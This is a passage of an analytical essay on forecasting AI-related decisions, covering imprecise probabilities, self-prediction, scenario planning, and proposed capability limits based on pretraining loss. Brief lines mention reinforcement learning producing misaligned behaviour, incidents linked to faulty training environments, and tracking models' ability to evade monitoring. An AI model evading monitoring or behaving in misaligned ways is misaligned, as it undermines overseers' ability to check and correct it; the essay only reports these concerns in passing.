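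The results also cover large sets of forecasts. If superforecasters give some events a 60% chance and others 70%, the events given 70% will probably happen more often, but this doesn't show that 70% was right for any one of them. People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results don't extend to decisions several years away. The questions also ranged from Chinese economic growth to North Korean nuclear tests, so the results don't measure accuracy on decisions alone.

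### Giving a range

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can give a range, such as 20% to 60%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The forecaster would pay up to 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, sell one for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

Such a range is sometimes enough to make a decision without an exact probability. Suppose a software company would lose $10 million if the government withdrew the AI model it depends on, but could avoid the whole loss by preparing a substitute now. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of withdrawal exceeds the cost of preparing divided by $10 million. If the substitute costs $1 million, the break-even chance is 10%. The whole range is above that, so the company should prepare. If the substitute costs $7 million, the break-even chance is 70%. The whole range is below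 that, so the company shouldn't prepare.

If the substitute costs $5 million, the break-even chance is 50%, which is inside the range. Without a substitute, the expected loss is between $2 million and $6 million. A company that uses the middle of the range, 40%, expects to lose $4 million and won't pay $5 million to avoid it. A company that wants to minimize its worst-case expected loss will pay, because $5 million is less than $6 million. The range alone doesn't settle which company is right, but it shows that the next thing to investigate is whether the chance is above or below 50%, since no other evidence can change the answer.

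The philosopher Levi (2007) accepts this kind of gap in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He thinks someone with indeterminate probabilities can be rational without ranking all the options. Friedman and colleagues disagree about one common case. If a forecaster thinks every value between 20% and 60% is equally likely to be the right one, the range gives the same expected value as a plain 40%. A range therefore matters to the decision only if the forecaster declines to say how likely the values inside it are.

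Obama's advisers gave him a range too. If the benefit of catching bin Laden was three times the harm of a failed raid, the raid was worthwhile at any chance of success above 25%, so even the most doubtful adviser's estimate supported it. But forecasters can also use ranges to avoid ever being wrong, for example by always answering "0% to 100%".

### A firm 50% and a fragile 50%

Two forecasters can both say 50% for very different reasons. Suppose one is forecasting a regulator that has approved 50 of the last 100 applications, and the other is forecasting a new regulator that hasn't decided anything yet. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection to the record, gives 50% for both (51/102 for the old regulator and 1/2 for the new one).

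After each regulator approves one application, the forecast for the old regulator barely changes, to 52/103 (50.5%), while the forecast for the new one rises to 2/3 (67%). Knight made a similar distinction between an estimate and a person's confidence in it.

Both forecasts have the same expected Brier score for the next application, 0.25, but they differ over a series of applications. The chance that the next ten all succeed is about 0.15% with the old regulator and 1/11, or about 9%, with the new one. Anyone who treated the fragile 50% like a coin toss would underestimate the chance of a long run of approvals or refusals. Waiting or paying for information is also more valuable when a forecast is fragile.

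A good forecast can still change a lot. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. If an announcement tomorrow will settle the matter, a forecast of 50% today should become 0% or 100%, with an equal chance of each. When the price of the contract on access to Claude Fable 5 rose 75 points in a day, the government had just lifted its ban, so traders had good reason to change their minds. A 20-point change after a minor news story or a rewording of the same question is more worrying, because it means the original forecast had little basis.

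### Can a company forecast its own choice?

Levi and another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, argue that people shouldn't give odds on a choice they are still making, even though the people deciding seem best placed to forecast it. Neither philosopher objects to outsiders' forecasts, or to people forecasting their own choices when they aren't currently considering them.

Spohn argued in 1977 that the probabilities a decision-maker assigns to their own choices have no role in deciding. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes Spohn's reasoning that a decision-maker compares how good the options are and takes the best one, however probable it was. A board weighing a pause needs to know the chance of an accident if it continues and what it would lose from the delay if it stops, but a 70% chance that it will pause isn't a reason for or against pausing.

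Levi's argument uses bets. Suppose a company prefers pausing to continuing, and somebody offers it a contract that pays $1 if it pauses. The company can buy the contract and then pause, so it profits at any price below $1, and its betting odds imply a 100% chance of a pause. If the company also believes this, then continuing is no longer a real possibility for it, and it has nothing left to decide. Levi considers a different probability useless for deliberation if it can't guide bets or choices, though he doesn't call it incoherent to have one in mind.

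Hájek replies that betting odds are a bad measure of belief whenever the bet affects the event. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he would lie awake worrying about it. This is a good answer to Levi, but it means that Ramsey's way of measuring belief also fails for people who can influence what they are betting on.

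Hájek also thinks people making a decision have plenty of evidence about themselves. They know what they chose in similar situations, and, as the philosopher James Joyce argued, they have better evidence than any onlooker because they know their own intentions. Someone choosing between two job offers can reasonably think they have become more likely to accept one after that employer raises the salary by $10,000. A person can also be sure they will choose the best option while still working out which one it is.

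A company that refuses to give odds on its own decision also can't give odds on outcomes that depend on that decision. If it will need fewer chips next quarter only if it pauses, then without a probability for a pause it can't have one for its chip orders either. Liu and Price still defend Levi and Spohn's conclusion, which they connect to the special access people have to their own present states of mind. Roughly, if you ask me what I intend to do, I answer by considering what to do, not by looking for evidence about myself.

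Hájek finds the denial especially implausible for groups, and a company is a group. Suppose five directors will vote on a pause. One is firmly in favour, one is firmly against, and two are each 50% likely to vote yes, independently of each other. The fifth director, who is still undecided, can work out the chance of a pause without predicting their own vote:

- if the director votes yes, at least one of the two must also vote yes, and the chance is 75%
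- if the director votes no, both of them must vote yes, and the chance is 25%

Even Levi can accept these numbers, because he allows probabilities for what follows from each option. If the director also gives a 60% chance of voting yes, the overall chance of a pause is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. If the director won't give one, the forecast is a range from 25% to 75%. So the philosophical dispute makes less difference to a company than to a person alone, and the difference shrinks as the number of voters grows. An executive's stated odds have a more ordinary weakness, which is that the executive may want investors or regulators to believe them. (A decider who sees a forecast may also set out to defy it, and Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, suggests that even full information about a person might then not be enough to predict them.)

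### Five tests

These arguments suggest five checks on a probability for a single decision. The numerical limits are matters of judgment.

- Two people who read the resolution criteria separately should agree on how to settle a list of invented outcomes. The survey question that OpenAI voided by dropping its persuasion category would have failed this test if the list had included that possibility.
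- Reasonable reference classes, chosen before anyone calculates their rates, should give base rates within about 20 points of each other.
- The forecaster, or the method, should have a record of beating the base rate on at least 50 similar questions.
- Forecasters who haven't seen each other's numbers should roughly agree. Keynes noted that people who distrust their own judgment copy everyone else's, so agreement among traders who all watch the same price counts for little.
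- The forecaster should be able to say in advance which news would move the forecast and by how much, and other news should hardly move it.

A Supreme Court ruling can pass all five tests. Suppose the Court agrees to hear a case about training AI on copyrighted books, and the question is whether it will reverse or vacate the lower court's judgment. The Court publishes its judgments, so the criteria are easy to write. The reversal rates for all cases, for the Seventh Circuit and for the Ninth are within 16 percentage points of each other. The FantasySCOTUS crowd has beaten the base rate over hundreds of cases. If that crowd and a statistical model separately gave 70% and 75%, they would pass the test of agreement. The most important news before the ruling will probably come from the oral argument, whose date the Court announces in advance. A forecast of 72% would then be worth taking seriously,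 although we would still expect the Court to uphold more than a quarter of the rulings given that forecast.

Now suppose the question is whether the US government will take control of OpenAI by the end of 2030. "Take control" could mean buying most of the shares, appointing directors, or sending a letter like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The base rates are also far apart. The government ran the railways during the First World War and took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009, but for a typical large company the rate of such takeovers is probably well under 1% a year, or under 4% over four years. A forecaster could instead use only OpenAI's own history since it released ChatGPT in late 2022. After n years without an event, Laplace's method gives this chance of at least one in the next m years:

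1 − (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With four years behind and four ahead, the result is 1 − 5/9, or 44%.

Nobody has a scored record on many four-year forecasts of this kind. If forecasters agree, it may only be because they have read the same few essays about a national AI project. One serious accident or one election could move a careful forecast from 5% to 30%. Readers would learn something about the forecaster's beliefs from a published figure of 12%, but very little about OpenAI's future.

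Better wording would fix only the first of these failures. A forecaster could ask whether the federal government will own more than half of OpenAI's voting shares on 31 December 2030, but the base rates would still differ widely. It would be more useful to give a range for 2030 and exact probabilities for smaller steps that resolve sooner, such as whether the government will own any OpenAI shares at the end of 2027. Scores on many such questions would gradually build the track record that the 2030 forecast lacks.

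## Whether AI strategy should forecast decisions, prepare for them or try to change them

A company that would have to comply with a proposed AI law can spend money estimating whether the law will pass, preparing for it, or lobbying over it. Policy groups and AI developers face the same choice about vetoes, pauses and export controls. The three approaches use probabilities differently, so an estimate that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

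### When a forecast changes what to do

Suppose preparing for the law costs the company $1 million and saves it $4 million if the law passes. The break-even chance is 25%, which is the cost divided by the saving. Raising the forecast from 20% to 30% would therefore change the company's decision, while the larger increase from 40% to 60% would not, because the company should prepare at either figure.

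The company can also work out what a forecast would be worth before paying for it. Suppose it now puts the chance at 20%, and expects a careful forecast to say either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. Without the forecast it won't prepare, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 4, or $0.8 million. With the forecast, it will prepare if the answer is 30% and do nothing if the answer is 10%, so its average cost in millions is:

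0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 4) = 0.7

The forecast is worth up to $100,000. If the company started with an estimate of 50% and expected the forecast to be either 40% or 60%, the forecast would be worth nothing to it, however accurate.

People who favour forecasting therefore advise starting from the threshold and working hardest on probabilities close to it, where small errors can change the decision. A Kalshi political contract priced at 30 cents a week before the deadline implied a probability of only about 17% after the correction. A company would prepare for the law if it took the price at face value, but not if it applied the correction.

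Most organisations, however, can take more than one step. If the company could spend another $2 million to save another $4 million, that second step would be worth taking once the probability passed 50%, so a move in the forecast from 40% to 60% would change what the company should do. The more finely a company can adjust its preparations, the more often a change in the forecast is useful.

### Preparing for several futures

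A forecast helps only if somebody has thought to ask the question. No prediction market had offered a contract on the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but a customer with a substitute ready would have coped without a forecast.

The substitute would also have covered other problems. Suppose a company could lose its AI model through a government order, a long technical failure or a change in the supplier's terms, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening this year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a substitute costs $1 million and saves $4 million when the model is lost, the expected saving is about $1.08 million across all three risks, which is enough to justify buying it, but only $400,000 for any one of them.

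Scenario planning extends this idea to cases where nobody trusts the probabilities. Planners describe a few very different futures, work out how each plan would do in each future, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in all of them. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before one occurred.

Planners can compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any plan could have achieved in the same future. Suppose a policy group has a year to prepare, and either a major misuse of AI or a wave of job losses will make politicians want a new law. The table shows the group's influence on that law, scored from 0 to 10.

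| Group prepares for | Misuse comes first | Job losses come first | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Job losses only | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Both, with half the effort each | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Dividing the effort has the smallest worst-case regret. But a group that thinks misuse has a 60% chance of coming first would expect a score of 6.0 from preparing only for misuse and 4.6 from dividing its effort. The regret rule doesn't use these probabilities, so an unlikely future counts as much as a likely one. Adding a far-fetched scenario to the table can also change the result.

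### Betting on one trajectory

Leicht argued in 2025 that policy groups should not divide their effort. Commercial and geopolitical pressure blocks most AI policy outside brief "policy windows", such as the period after the first major misuse. Politicians have few fixed positions on AI, so a shock can change their positions substantially, but the technology changes so fast that a proposal may be out of date before a group finishes writing it. A group therefore needs its proposal, allies and reputation ready before the window opens.

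The reputation is the hardest to build quickly. Leicht thinks a group can lead on the issue of job losses only if it has already credibly shown concern about them, for example by working with unions. Each group should therefore choose one trajectory for AI and plan its hiring, alliances and policy work around it.

Leicht denies that a half-prepared group gets half the result, as the table assumes. If the group scores only 1 in either future, its worst regret rises from 5 to 9, and preparing only for misuse becomes the cautious choice, with a worst regret of 8. Also, if two groups each prepared for a different future, one of them would be fully prepared whatever happens.

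Leicht concedes that a group that bets wrong may be left "nearly obsolete", and relies on funders and on other groups' bets to cover the remaining trajectories. This will work only if the groups choose differently. If five groups each pick one of two trajectories by tossing a coin, the chance that they all pick the same one is 6%. If they have read the same forecasts and each has a 90% chance of picking the more popular trajectory, the chance rises to 59%. Leicht warns against strongly correlated decisions but doesn't explain how funders would prevent them.

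When California's Governor Newsom ordered new AI safety plans after the incidents of 2026, parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, were available for reuse. This supports having a text ready, but not tailoring it to a narrow forecast, since SB 1047 was a general safety bill.

Leicht's strategy still needs forecasts, because a group has to guess which window will open. But the group only has to guess better than its competitors, so it can do well with forecasts that would score badly in a forecasting tournament.

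### What influence is worth

People who can affect a decision have reason to object to treating it as something to predict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to a policy group, in whatever units it uses, and a campaign would raise the chance of passage from 30% to 35%. The campaign is worth:

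(0.35 − 0.30) × 100 = 5

The group should run the campaign if it costs less than 5. Raising the chance from 70% to 75% would also be worth 5, so the group mainly needs to know how far it can move the probability. The starting probability helps it estimate this, because a campaign can usually do more when the decision is close.

Estimates of influence are much harder to check than forecasts. To detect that a campaign raised the probability of a decision from 30% to 35%, researchers would need about 700 similar decisions with a campaign and 700 without one for the difference to equal two standard errors. No policy group will ever have such a record, so a group can easily believe that its work raised the probability by five percentage points when it had no effect.

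Campaigners may also treat their hopes as forecasts. Suppose a group gives its bill an 80% chance of passing when the evidence supports only 35%. If the bill fails, having prepared for that would save the group four times what the preparation cost, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 25%. The group thinks that chance is 20% and does nothing, although the evidence supports 65%. As a safeguard, the group can write down the bill's chance of passing with the campaign and without it, and ask somebody with no stake in the bill to do the same. A confident public forecast may attract supporters, but the group still needs an honest private one for planning.

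### What follows if the decision goes one way

Conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an accident if a company pauses, can serve all three approaches. A forecaster can combine them with the chance of a pause to get the overall chance of an accident. A customer or regulator can use them to prepare for what would probably follow a pause. A campaigner may want to compare the chance of an accident with and without a pause, but this comparison can be badly misleading.

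Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a serious hidden flaw. Companies see warning signs and pause work on 16 of the 20 flawed models and on 8 of the 80 sound ones. A pause cuts the chance of an accident from 30% to 20% for a flawed model, and from 2% to 1% for a sound one.

| | Flawed models | Sound models | Expected accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 16 | 8 | 3.28 | 14% |
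| Company continues | 4 | 72 | 2.64 | 3.5% |

Accidents are four times as common after a pause as without one, even though pausing makes every model safer. This is because companies pause in response to warning signs, and models with warning signs are more likely to have accidents. If companies paused work on all 100 models, there would be 4.8 accidents on average, compared with 7.6 if they never paused.

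An insurer who hears about a pause should use the 14%, because a pause is a sign of danger. A campaigner who used it would wrongly conclude that pauses cause accidents. If the company publishes its models' warning signs, forecasters could estimate the effect of pausing by comparing models with the same signs. They could also forecast what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to pause, but nobody could score those forecasts unless a company agreed to toss the coin in some cases.

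This problem affects proposals to let markets guide policy. In 2000, Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system that would use markets to judge whether policies deliver the promised results (Asterisk, 2026). Traders would set prices by what usually accompanies a policy, so the prices could make an effective policy look bad.

### Tying a decision to a measured trend

A company can limit its own discretion by promising to act when a measurement reaches a set level. If trends are easier to forecast than choices, this kind of rule should make the company's choice more predictable. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about such a rule in late 2026.

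On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The post doesn't set a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

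OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had been a little more specific eight days earlier, when he said he expected new transformative capabilities once pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reached about 0.68 to 0.70. The advance in monitoring that would let developers pass a limit could be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning, for example. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies split text into units of different sizes. Anthropic uses more units per word, which lowers its perplexity per unit, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit than they are.

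On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measurements but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit. The first is that it misses progress from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

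| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second reason, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that companies could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan's third reason is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

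A loss limit might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared publicly downloadable models with similar perplexity and found that their Epoch scores rose about half as fast as the top score among all publicly downloadable models (95% confidence range 35% to 75%). If the same share applied to the overall trend of 14 points a year, a limit would reduce it to about 7. Ivanov doubts that the result applies exactly to the leading companies' models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

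Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Several measures are harder to game than one, but measuring the last two takes much more judgment than reading a loss from a graph.

### Would such rules make decisions predictable?

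A company's rule that it will stop when some measure reaches a limit helps a forecaster only if the rule is still in force at that point and the company obeys it. If there is a 90% chance that the measure reaches the limit by some date, and a 63% chance that the rule is then still in force and obeyed, the chance that the company stops by that date is about 57%. The outcome is still almost as uncertain as a coin toss. A joint agreement has a further weakness if each company obeys only while the others do. With four companies, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping to the agreement, there is about a 66% chance that it lasts.

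The date when models will reach the limit can also be hard to estimate. If the limit is 0.039 below the lowest loss so far, models would reach it in three months at the rate OpenAI's loss has been falling since February 2026, but would have taken 21 months at the earlier rate.

The end of a halt would be harder to forecast than its start, because it would depend on developers reaching a research milestone and on somebody judging that they had. Faisal describes a different proposal by Amodei, in which companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Anyone who knows when training finished can calculate when the wait ends. But the wait could end before researchers understand the model, so this rule may be less safe than one based on a milestone, even though it is more predictable.

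A trend can also be easy to forecast while its consequences are not. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* notes that researchers can predict how pretraining performance improves with scale but have struggled to predict scores on tests of what models can do. In a comment on OpenAI's graph, quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. So companies could agree on a limit, and forecasters could correctly predict when models would reach it, without anyone knowing whether it was set at a sensible level.

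Some laws already have this problem. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer. If that figure counts all stages of training, a forecaster who knew each model's training compute could have predicted whether the threshold would cover it, but the threshold would have missed many of the models that worried legislators.

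### Do decision-makers use forecasts?

There is little evidence that forecasts have changed policy. In Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus reviewed about 194,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and judged 6,797 of them potentially useful to people who weren't betting. Contracts on risks such as military strikes had the clearest audience. During the 2026 Iran war, energy traders and shipping companies could use the probabilities, often by reading them in the news. The reviewer also judged 196 contracts on tariffs useful for business decisions.

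The article is much more negative about contracts on AI. It found a few dozen, with $25 million in trading, and judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. For example, Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI cover too short a period for planning and depend on a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. The article says that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact", and that nobody has adopted its conditional questions for making decisions either.

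The former Metaculus executive has inside knowledge of one forecasting site but now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with markets. The article also looks mostly for visible demand, but a shipping company that changed a route because of a forecast would have little reason to announce it. A better test would be to ask managers to record what they plan to do, show them the forecast, and count how many change their plans.

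Leicht argues that AI policy groups left predictions about politics, as well as technology, out of their plans. In 2023 and 2024, according to Leicht, the groups failed to plan for AI's growing economic importance and for a partisan reaction against safety rules, though they could have foreseen both. Leicht blames a shortage of people who turn predictions into political plans. The groups may instead have foreseen the trouble but lacked the power to prevent it.

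Measured trends and incidents seem to have influenced AI companies more than forecasts of decisions have. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and gave as its first reason that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed the delay alongside proposals for regulation. OpenAI cited Astra's capabilities and early signs that AI was speeding up research when it told policymakers that they had a "closing window" to act. These public explanations may leave out commercial reasons, but none relies on a probability that a rival or a government would act.

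Companies care what their rivals will decide. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Suppose a pause gives a company a benefit of 5 from reduced risk, but a loss of 10 if its rivals continue or 2 if they pause too. If the chance that they will pause is p, the expected loss is 10 − 8p, so the company should pause when p is above 62.5%. If a forecast it trusted rose from 50% to 70%, the company would switch from continuing to pausing. No AI company seems to have said publicly that it used such a forecast.
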